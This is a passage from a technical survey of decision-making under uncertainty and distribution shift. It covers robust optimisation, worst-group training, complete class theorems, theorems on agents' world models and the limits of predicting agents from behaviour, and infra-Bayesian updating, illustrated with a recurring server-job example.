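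Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, give a simple example of the transport version. The data follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and the loss is the first coordinate. If moving a point carries a penalty of $1/(2\lambda)$ times the squared distance, the adversary's best plan is to move every point by $\lambda$ in the direction of higher loss. An adversary limited instead to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\rho$ would shift the exact normal distribution in the same direction by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. When the designer has only a sample, the first adversary still moves every point, but the second can only put more weight on the points with high losses, so it cannot raise the average loss above the largest loss in the sample.

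*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) combines transport cost and Kullback–Leibler divergence for planning under rare extreme events. Its adversary has a single budget for a weighted sum of the two.

### Deriving the Kullback–Leibler formula

Searching every distribution in a set looks hopeless, but for a Kullback–Leibler ball the search reduces to choosing one number. Let $Z$ be the loss of a fixed rule and $\rho$ the radius of the ball. Then

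$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}E_Q[Z]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big]\Big\},$$

where "inf" means the lowest value, or the limit if no $\lambda$ attains it.

To prove this, we take any $\lambda>0$ and build a tilted distribution $Q_\lambda$ by multiplying each outcome's probability under $P$ by $e^{Z/\lambda}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. From the definition of the divergence, any $Q$ in the ball satisfies

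$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\frac{E_Q[Z]}{\lambda}+\ln E_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big].$$

A divergence is never negative, so

$$E_Q[Z]\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big]\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big].$$

Every $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. The first inequality becomes an equality if $Q=Q_\lambda$, and the second if $Q$ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. As $\lambda$ falls, the tilt grows and $Q_\lambda$ moves steadily away from $P$. At the $\lambda$ where it reaches the edge, both equalities hold, so the bound is exact. (If the ball is large enough to contain a distribution with all its weight on the largest loss, that loss is the worst case, and the formula approaches it as $\lambda$ falls to zero.)

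In the server job, suppose the server had changed in 5% of past jobs. "Always run" then loses 0.5 on average. With $\rho=0.1$, the minimum is at $\lambda\approx7.2$ and the worst-case average loss is 1.73, which corresponds to a 17.3% probability of a change. The best rule switches at 13.0%, so the agent should ask when the alarm sounds. It should always run if $\rho$ is below about 0.05, and always ask only if $\rho$ is above about 1.5.

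The exponential makes the formula very sensitive to large losses. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) assumes that the average of $e^{Z/\lambda}$ is finite. With lognormal losses, this average is infinite for every $\lambda$, and so is the worst case, however small the ball. Capping the likelihood ratio avoids this. Simeone explains that if $Q$ can multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$, the worst case is the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. With a cap of 5, the probability of a change can rise from 5% to at most 25%.

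### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a much smaller set of distributions. They divided the training data into known groups and let $Q$ be any mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst group.

They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 faces are blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a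 contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 examples contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

The training algorithm uses exponential weights on Nature's side, so groups with high losses gain weight. It then updates the network, counting each example according to its group's weight. This added less than 5% to the running time.

At first the method mostly failed. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, and a network with no loss on any example has no loss on its worst group either. The worst-group objective then has nothing left to improve, even if the network merely memorised the 56 unusual birds. Results improved when Sagawa and colleagues regularised the networks strongly, either by penalising large parameters far more than usual or by stopping the training early. These are the accuracies on the worst group of the test data,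 in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst-group loss, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Worst-group loss, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Regularisation without the worst-group objective lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. A network that minimises the average loss but can't fit all the data fits the smallest group worst. With early stopping, the worst-group objective lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Combining the objective with a strong penalty on parameters also worked on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

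A simpler remedy is to give rare groups more weight from the start. With both methods tuned, this did nearly as well as worst-group training on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%). Sagawa and colleagues also proved a result that resembles Wald's. If the loss is convex in the parameters, and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact, then the robust solution is a minimiser of the loss under some fixed weighting of the data. That weighting corresponds to a least favourable prior. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and in a two-point counterexample the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. Wald could make his problem convex by allowing randomised rules, but people normally deploy a single network.

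In 2022 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported that balancing the groups in the training data did about as well as this method on Waterbirds and CelebA. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues got similar accuracies on those datasets by retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a small balanced sample. All these methods need someone to name the groups in advance for at least part of the data. The networks in the table, ResNet50 and BERT, are also far smaller than the leading models of 2025–2026, so the accuracies are not a forecast for those models. The warning about memorised examples should still apply to any model that can fit its training data perfectly.

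### How large should the set be?

The usual objection to these methods is that the worst case is too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues used groups partly for this reason, since a wide ball around the training data can prepare a model for distributions that nobody expects to meet. Rectangular sets add further pessimism. If a planner has a range for each of 50 breakdown probabilities, the robust agent acts as though all 50 were at their upper ends at once. One remedy, which planning theorists call "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many of the probabilities may differ from their estimates.

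The size of the set can come from the amount of data. Simeone starts from an agent that treats past frequencies as the true probabilities. For a fixed action and a large sample, the true expected result is worse than this agent's estimate about half the time. The remedy is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the truth is one of the distributions the agent has guarded against, so the result can be worse than the guarantee with probability at most $\delta$. For total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, a sufficient radius with $k$ possible states and $n$ observations is

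$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the server job $k=2$. With $\delta=0.05$, and a change in 5% of past jobs, the formula gives:

| Past jobs | Highest probability of a change | Rule | Guaranteed average loss | Average loss if the true probability is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.198 | Ask only on an alarm | 1.67 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | Always run | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.065 | Always run | 0.65 | 0.50 |

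The switch comes at about 340 past jobs. The same argument works for robust planning if the set of transition probabilities contains the true ones with probability $1-\delta$. Simeone adds that, in large samples, sets defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence give the tightest guarantees among sets that control disappointment in this way.

This answers the charge of pessimism when the only problem is a small sample, but it doesn't help with distribution shift, because the observations all come from the old distribution. After 10,000 jobs the set's upper limit is 6.5%. If an intruder then starts changing 30% of the servers, "always run" loses 3.0 on average instead of the guaranteed maximum of 0.65. More old data would make the set even smaller. To allow for a shift, the designer needs other evidence of how much the environment can change, such as how much past months differed, and such evidence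 is often scarce.

### Causes of shift

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the harm from a shift with a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. If each unsold item costs the shop 1 and each missed sale costs 3, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. If past demand was normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, this is about 113 items, and the shop runs out a quarter of the time. If mean demand rises to 130 but the order stays the same, the shop runs out about 80% of the time.

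Their tutorial sorts the causes of shift into five types, here with examples from the server:

| Cause | Example | Distribution the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| New regime | The company moves its servers to another region | The old distribution, corrected for the move |
| Stress | A planner wants to prepare for a rare outage | An adverse but plausible one |
| Context | Servers fail more often in hot weather | The one for today's temperature |
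| Partial observation | A noisy alarm sounds | The one that Bayes' theorem gives after the alarm |
| Equilibrium | Many agents choose among the same servers | The one that their choices jointly produce |

A worst-case set suits stressed conditions and new regimes about which the designer knows little, but it is a poor substitute for information the agent already has. For example, if failures depend on temperature, a set wide enough to cover every season makes the agent too cautious for most of the year, when it could use a thermometer to identify the season.

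In the last type, the decisions themselves cause the shift. Suppose server A responds in 2 seconds plus 10 seconds times the share of agents that use it, and server B in 4 seconds plus 10 seconds times its own share. Yesterday the agents split evenly, so A took 7 seconds and B took 9. If every agent therefore picks A today, all of them wait 12 seconds, while B would have taken 4. With 60% on A, both servers take 8 seconds and no agent gains by switching. Cheng and colleagues describe *mean-field games*, which model this kind of equilibrium among very many agents. In equilibrium, each agent responds as well as it can to the behaviour of the whole population, and these responses together produce that same behaviour.

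A worst-case guarantee still holds when the environment reacts, as long as the resulting distribution stays inside the set. A set built around past data may be too small to contain it. If each agent allows for either server being a second slower than yesterday, the worst cases are 8 seconds for A and 10 for B, so they all still pick A and wait 12 seconds. Mean-field games avoid this error, but they assume that no single agent can change the distribution. That assumption fails when an agent's own requests lead an operator to change the server. The agent's designer then has to work out a separate set of distributions for each policy the agent might follow.

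## 2018–2025: What good performance implies about an agent's beliefs

The criteria so far are meant to help a designer choose a rule. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, often face the reverse problem of working out what an agent that performs well must believe. The complete class theorem seems to offer an answer, because any rule that no other rule dominates is a Bayes rule for some prior.

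*Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) argues that the complete class theorem is the best justification for Bayesian decision theory because it appeals only to outcomes. Two older arguments appeal to exploitation. In a Dutch book, someone with inconsistent probabilities accepts bets that are certain to lose money overall. In a money pump, someone with circular preferences keeps paying to trade one item for another. Demski objects that both arguments depend on hypothetical games the agent may never play, and that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. The complete class theorem is about the decision the agent actually faces, and it identifies a better rule rather than a way to exploit the agent.

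His example has two states and four actions. Three actions, with payoffs of (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1), dominate the fourth. Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) dominates (2, 2), but no prior makes (2, 2) the best choice. A fair coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) averages 5.5 in each state, so an agent that takes the guaranteed 2 gets 3.5 less on average, whatever the state.

Wald's set-up gives the agent the alarm's error rates, which is awkward for an argument meant to derive probabilities from scratch. Demski moves the errors into the states, so that "changed server, silent alarm" becomes a state of its own. The theorem still holds, but it no longer excludes any rule in the server job. After an alarm, asking more often raises the loss if the server is unchanged and lowers it if the server has changed. The same is true after silence, so no rule dominates any other. Even asking only when the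 alarm is silent is now admissible, because it suits an agent who thinks the alarm mostly sounds on unchanged servers.

### Described as Bayesian, or built that way

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, raised two objections in the comments on Demski's post. She pointed to the forecaster who always announces zero, which led him to correct his statement of the theorem. She also objected that the theorem shows only that an admissible rule can be described as maximising an average under some prior, not that such a calculation produced the rule.

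She first made this point about group choice, where people take the place of states and each person gets a weight. Nash bargaining, for example, maximises the product of two people's gains. If they can divide 10 units in any way, each gets 5, which is consistent with equal weights. If each unit for the second person takes 2 from the first, the first gets 5 and the second gets 2.5, which is consistent only with weights of 1 to 2. Each outcome fits some set of weights, but no fixed set would have predicted both.

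Minimax regret behaves in the same way. In the server job, the minimax regret rule is a Bayes rule only for $p=12/17$, or 0.71. If the loss from asking on an unchanged server falls from 3 to 1, the minimax regret rule uses "ask only on an alarm" with probability 5/9 and "always ask" otherwise, and it is a Bayes rule only for $p=4/9$, or 0.44. The implied prior has fallen although nobody has learned anything about the server. An observer who took 0.71 to be the agent's belief would have wrongly predicted that the agent would now always ask.

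Demski replied that he basically agreed, and wondered what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the comparison with bargaining might suggest. A defender can say a little more when several decisions depend on the same state. Suppose the agent has two jobs on one server, one with each cost of asking, and its losses add up:

| Plan for the two jobs | Total risk if unchanged | Total risk if changed |
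|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret for each job separately | 1.44 | 11.44 |
| Ask only on an alarm for the first job; for the second, do so with probability 0.36 and otherwise always ask | 1.31 | 11.36 |

The second plan is better in both states, so an agent that acts on two different priors for the same server could do better whichever state holds. The theorem is therefore more informative than it looks in a single problem, but only if the agent considers the jobs together. Even then, it doesn't show how the agent reaches its decisions.

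### Preferences with gaps

The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Wald assigns each outcome a numerical loss. Demski sketches a version that starts from a ranking in each state instead, but that ranking is also complete. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that an agent can avoid dominated choices without complete preferences.

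Suppose the agent cares about both server downtime and exposed customer records, but has no rate for trading one against the other. It prefers 9 minutes of downtime to 10, but has no preference between either of these and exposing one record. It could swap 9 minutes for the exposed record, then the record for 10 minutes, and end up worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, while still having no preference between the exposed record and either amount of downtime.

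John Wentworth and David Lorell replied later that year that such an agent can gain by committing in advance to certain trades, and that it then acts as if it had ranked options it could not compare before. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces 10 minutes of downtime or the exposure of two records. It may swap the 10 minutes for the exposure of one record, or the two exposures for 9 minutes of downtime. If it never swaps without a clear preference, it has an even chance of 10 minutes of downtime or two exposed records. If it commits to both swaps, it has an even chance of 9 minutes or one record, which is better by its own standards.

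This reply shows that gaps can leave an agent worse off, but not that the agent must fill all of them. It can leave options unranked where no combination of trades brings a gain of this kind. Thornley's objection therefore seems right about what the theorem proves, although an agent that plans far ahead may have fewer gaps than one that considers each trade separately.

### The cost of computing a rule

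Wald's risk function can include a penalty for gathering data, but the theorem doesn't account for the effort of calculation. With ten on-off monitors instead of one alarm, there are 1,024 possible readings and about $10^{308}$ rules that don't randomise, too many for any agent to compare one by one.

Even in the original job, accounting for computation can reverse a comparison between two rules. Suppose working out what the alarm means adds $c$ to the risk, so that asking only on an alarm has risks of $0.6+c$ and $6+c$ in the two states. If $c$ is above 1.125, the agent does better in both states by ignoring the alarm and asking at random 57.5% of the time. That mixture is inadmissible when $c$ is zero.

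One reply is to apply the theorem only to rules the agent has the resources to compute, and to count the computing each rule requires as part of its risk. If there are finitely many such rules and the agent can mix them without extra computing, Wald's argument still works. Every undominated rule the agent can compute then has the lowest average risk among those rules under some prior. But the agent need not use Bayes' theorem to carry out the rule, so its performance is even weaker evidence of how it reasons.

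### Doing well under many shifts

If an agent asks only when there is an alarm, we can infer only that it acts as if the probability of a change were between 0.130 and 0.706. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) draw much more precise conclusions by assuming that the agent performs well under many different shifts. They conclude that it must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

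The agent is told what has shifted, and it must have low regret after every local intervention and under any random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes or remaps a variable's value without regard to the other variables. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, and no single policy may be best in every version of the environment. Whoever recovers the model must know the agent's utility function.

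If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects its utility, except in environments with finely tuned probabilities. If its regret is at most $\delta$, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the recovered model may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

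The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose someone hides the alarm, so the agent should ask when the probability of a change is above 3/8. A tester wants to know $c$, the probability that installing an old operating system leads to a change. The tester tells the agent that someone has installed the old system with probability $q$ and otherwise restored the server to its unchanged state. The probability of a change is then $qc$. If the agent switches from running to asking at $q=0.5$, then $c=0.75$. (If $c$ is below 3/8, the agent never switches, so the tester mixes in servers that someone has deliberately changed.)

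The tester repeats this with a new operating system. If the agent now switches at $q=0.75$, then $c=0.5$. Because the tester specified which system was installed, the difference shows that the choice of system affects changes and isn't merely correlated with them. An agent with regret of up to 0.4 could switch at any $qc$ between 0.325 and 0.425. A switch at $q=0.5$ would then show only that $c$ is between 0.65 and 0.85.

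These assumptions are demanding for a real system. Nobody can check an agent's regret after every intervention on every relevant variable, and some of those variables are hidden. Most agents that act over time also affect the environment their payoff depends on, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents. The theorem seems more useful as a limit on training. If the training data show that old operating systems and changed servers go together, but not which one causes the other, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts.

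### Reaching many goals

In a second theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). By "world model" they mean an estimate, with a bounded error, of the transition probabilities in a Markov decision process. People also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

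The environment has finitely many situations, the agent can observe them fully, and it can get from any situation to any other. The transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* $n$ is the length of the longest one. The agent does not randomise, and for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

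$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that amount to a bet. Suppose the agent must restart a server 100 times, and its first action commits it to a target of either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. It can't influence the number of successes, so it should pick the more likely target. As $r$ rises, an optimal agent switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches the median number of successes. If it switches at $r=30$, each restart succeeds with probability about 0.3.

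Even a fairly poor agent reveals a lot about the true probability by where it switches. If that probability is 0.3 and the agent only has to achieve half the best possible chance of success, it must still switch somewhere between $r=28$ and $r=32$. The range is narrow because the number of successes in a long goal is so predictable.

The general error bound is less informative for rare events. For $n=100$ and $\delta=0.5$, it is 0.09 when $P=0.3$, but 0.006, or six times the probability itself, when $P=0.001$. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still know almost nothing about how likely a rare breakdown is.

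The result also does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target, not the probability that the action will succeed.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

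*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can't fully observe. For agents that randomise, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two targets succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the server.

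These theorems answer part of Taylor's objection. Savage's method of inferring beliefs from preferences can assign a model even to an agent that acts at random, and the model need not be true. Richens and colleagues recover the actual transition probabilities, because an agent with wrong ones would fail too often. But they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan.

The original theorem would not apply to an agent that manages real servers. Software updates change the transition probabilities, the agent sees only part of the system, and it can't return to its earlier situation after it deletes the only backup. The test suggests that the method can tolerate some failures by the agent, but it used a small simulated environment with fixed probabilities, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the environment violates the assumptions.

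### Predicting an agent in a new environment

A safety evaluator usually can't question an agent about every possible shift or goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what the evaluator can predict from watching the agent in one environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under some causal model, which correctly predicts the effect of each decision in that environment but may be wrong elsewhere.

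Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which the evaluator can't tell apart, and blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

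Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI should choose B. Suppose it will also treat patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce the table exactly. With the second drug, the success rates are 20% for A and 80% for B under one model, and 80% for A and 40% for B under the other. The evaluator can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

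The range of possibilities follows from the table. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. They contribute 20 percentage points to A's overall success rate and 40 to B's. The other 60% never had a blood pressure of 1 while the evaluator was watching, so the AI could believe anything about how they will respond. A's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B's from 40% to 100%. B could be as much as 40 points worse than A or 80 points better.

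The evaluator can rule out a treatment only if the other one is better under every model that fits the data. If more than two-thirds of patients had started with a blood pressure of 1, and the success rates among them were unchanged, B's lowest possible success rate would be above A's highest, and the evaluator could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

Less knowledge of the shift makes the AI harder to predict:

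| What the evaluator knows | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| A drug sets everyone's blood pressure to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 90% of new patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The middle row applies to new patients whose blood pressure is 1. Its figures are guaranteed limits that may be too pessimistic. The last row holds for any data. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that some variable has shifted but nobody specifies how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

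The evaluator can narrow the range by watching the AI in several environments, provided the AI's model also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in each one. For example, a trial that set some patients' blood pressure to 1 would provide information missing from the original data. The two theorems on world models reach stronger conclusions in the same way, by assuming access to the agent's choices under many shifts or many goals.

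The range widens if the AI's objective differs from the one the evaluator measures. Suppose that when a patient is healthy, the AI's measure of success agrees at least 90% of the time, but the evaluator knows nothing about the other cases. The limits in the first row become −0.64 and −0.82. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the AI's measure relates to health, both limits fall to −1, even though the evaluator knows exactly what the second drug does.

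## 2020–2026: When the truth is outside the agent's hypotheses

Bayes' theorem can only redistribute belief among the hypotheses an agent starts with. If the true environment isn't one of them, the hypotheses are *misspecified*, and more data may make the agent more confident of something false.

### Confidence in a false hypothesis

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin. It believes that the coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time, and starts with even odds between the two. After 100 typical tosses, 50 of them heads, its odds in favour of 40% are

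$$\frac{0.4^{50}\times0.6^{50}}{0.7^{50}\times0.3^{50}}=\left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50}\approx 794.$$

The agent is now almost certain that tails has a probability of 0.6, so it will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on tails but is worth only 50 cents.

With independent observations and finitely many hypotheses, belief settles on the hypothesis $Q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ from the true distribution $P$. This follows from the law of large numbers, because each observation on average changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their divergences. For the fair coin, the divergences are 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one, so the odds in favor of the 40% hypothesis grow by about 7% per toss.

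The nearest hypothesis may still lead to worse decisions than one further away. If someone keeps offering the tails bet at 55 cents, the agent keeps buying and loses 5 cents a toss on average. An agent that was certain of 70% heads would refuse every time and lose nothing. (It would do badly if the offers were for bets on heads.)

Belief may never settle if two hypotheses are equally near the truth. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, and the only hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 40% or 60%. The odds between them depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which is typically around 100. A difference of 100 gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1, and chance alone determines which hypothesis they favour.

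When observations depend on one another, the nearest hypothesis may not be a good approximation either. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles on 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best this agent can do. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each run of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of about 2/3, just before a run of tails twice as long.

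### Hypotheses that are sets

In 2020 the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed *infra-Bayesianism* as a way for an agent to learn when none of its hypotheses is true. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that a real-world agent is always misspecified, because the world contains the agent and may contain other agents more complex than it is. Kosoy said in an interview with Filan (2021) that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

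One reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the obstacle, because an agent can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart with one well-chosen question, even if it could never compute what either predicts in general. Someone replied that such cases exist but are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe.

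An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a closed, convex set of distributions. It can describe one regularity, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest open. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected payoff over the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, and picks the policy with the highest value. It can also hold several such hypotheses with ordinary prior weights. It then takes the policy's lowest expected payoff within each set and averages these using the weights.

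The hypothesis that each toss of the coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 is true. An agent that holds only this hypothesis will pay at most 30 cents for a bet on tails and 40 cents for a bet on heads, so it never overpays. But it turns down a bet on tails at 45 cents, which would be a bargain.

### Updating without a change of plan

As the urn example showed, an agent that judges by the worst prior and updates each prior by Bayes' theorem may abandon its own plan. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by storing more than probabilities. Each element of a set consists of a distribution $P$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it assigns to a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda E_P[f]+b$. Suppose the agent observes an event $E$, and $g$ is the payoff it would have received under its plan. The update is

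$$\lambda E_P[f]+b\ \ \longrightarrow\ \ \lambda E_P[\mathbf 1_E\,f]+\Big(b+\lambda E_P[(1-\mathbf 1_E)\,g]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_E$ is 1 if $E$ happened and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps only the cases that are still possible. The offset stores what the plan would have earned in the cases that the observation has ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of 0 has value 0 and a certain payoff of 1 has value 1, which doesn't affect the ranking of its options.

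In the urn example, the agent wins $100 on yellow and otherwise planned to bet on black. After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the values are:

| Black balls among the 60 | Offset from yellow | Total for a bet on red | Total for a bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $66.67 | $100.00 | $66.67 |
| 30 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 60 | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 |

The lowest total is $33.33 for red and $66.67 for black, so the agent still bets on black. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

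The update depends on what the agent would have done in cases that did not occur. An example from Kosoy and Appel's introduction shows how much this can matter. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Now the coin lands heads, and the guaranteed values, before rescaling, are:

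| What the agent would have said after tails | Value of saying "heads" now | Value of saying "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

The right answer after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. An agent that misremembers its own policy will therefore update wrongly, no matter how good its model of the coin is.

### Environments that respond to the policy

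Misspecification is hard to avoid when someone else predicts the agent. In Gelb's example, a bettor called Bob faces two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A skilled predictor, Omega, chooses which one to ask. Bob gains $1.10 if he answers correctly, loses $1 if he doesn't, and may decline. He assumes that the answer he gives has no bearing on whether it is right, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega can foresee his answers and ask a question he will get wrong, unless he would get both right, which has a probability of 1/4. His expected payoff is

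$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

An infra-Bayesian bettor whose set leaves Omega's choice open declines to bet, because any bet might have a negative expected payoff. Bob's mistake is to rule out from the start the hypothesis that Omega picks questions this way. A Bayesian who gave that hypothesis some weight would also learn to decline.

*Newcomb's problem* makes the dependence more explicit. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

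If the agent puts both possible forecasts in its set, the worst case is an empty box, and it takes both boxes for a guaranteed $1. Kosoy and Appel fix this with the *Nirvana trick*, a fictional rule that gives the agent an infinite reward whenever it contradicts the forecast. The worst case is then always a correct forecast, so taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. The version with an infinite reward works only for policies that don't randomise. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's later overview, describes a theorem for agents that meet such problems repeatedly. The theorem requires *pseudocausality*, which means roughly that outcomes can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

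### What the regret bounds guarantee

The worst case over a fixed set says nothing about learning which set is right. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, address this. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks an action $a$, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns to each action a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The model is true if the actual distribution lies in the set in every round. The environment may otherwise change as it likes, including in response to what the agent did earlier. The best guaranteed reward per round under $M$ is

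$$V_M=\max_a\ \min_{P\in M(a)}E_P[\text{reward}],$$

and regret is the highest value of $T\,V_M$ minus the agent's expected total reward, over all environments that fit $M$.

Suppose the agent sends each job to one of ten servers, and one true model assumes only that server 3 finishes at least 70% of its jobs on time. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, at least 70% of the agent's jobs finish on time in the long run, even if the agent doesn't know which model is true. If server 3 actually finishes 80% on time, the guarantee is still 70%, unless the agent's class also contains a model in which server 3 finishes at least 80% on time. When several models are true, the guarantee is the highest that any of them supports.

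The algorithm estimates the environment with a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts are inconsistent with it. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting forever. With 1,000 models and a 5% chance of failure, the market's total inaccuracy, measured by squared Hellinger distance (at most 1 per round), stays below $\ln(40{,}000)\approx10.6$ over any number of rounds. The agent then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible models predict or help to tell those models apart.

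Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two kinds of problem. In robust linear bandits, where a model is a point in a $Z$-dimensional space and sets linear constraints on the outcomes, their bound grows in proportion to $Z$, while Kosoy's earlier one grew with $Z^2$. The other is robust planning in episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ situations and $A$ actions. There the bound over $T$ episodes is

$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,T}$$

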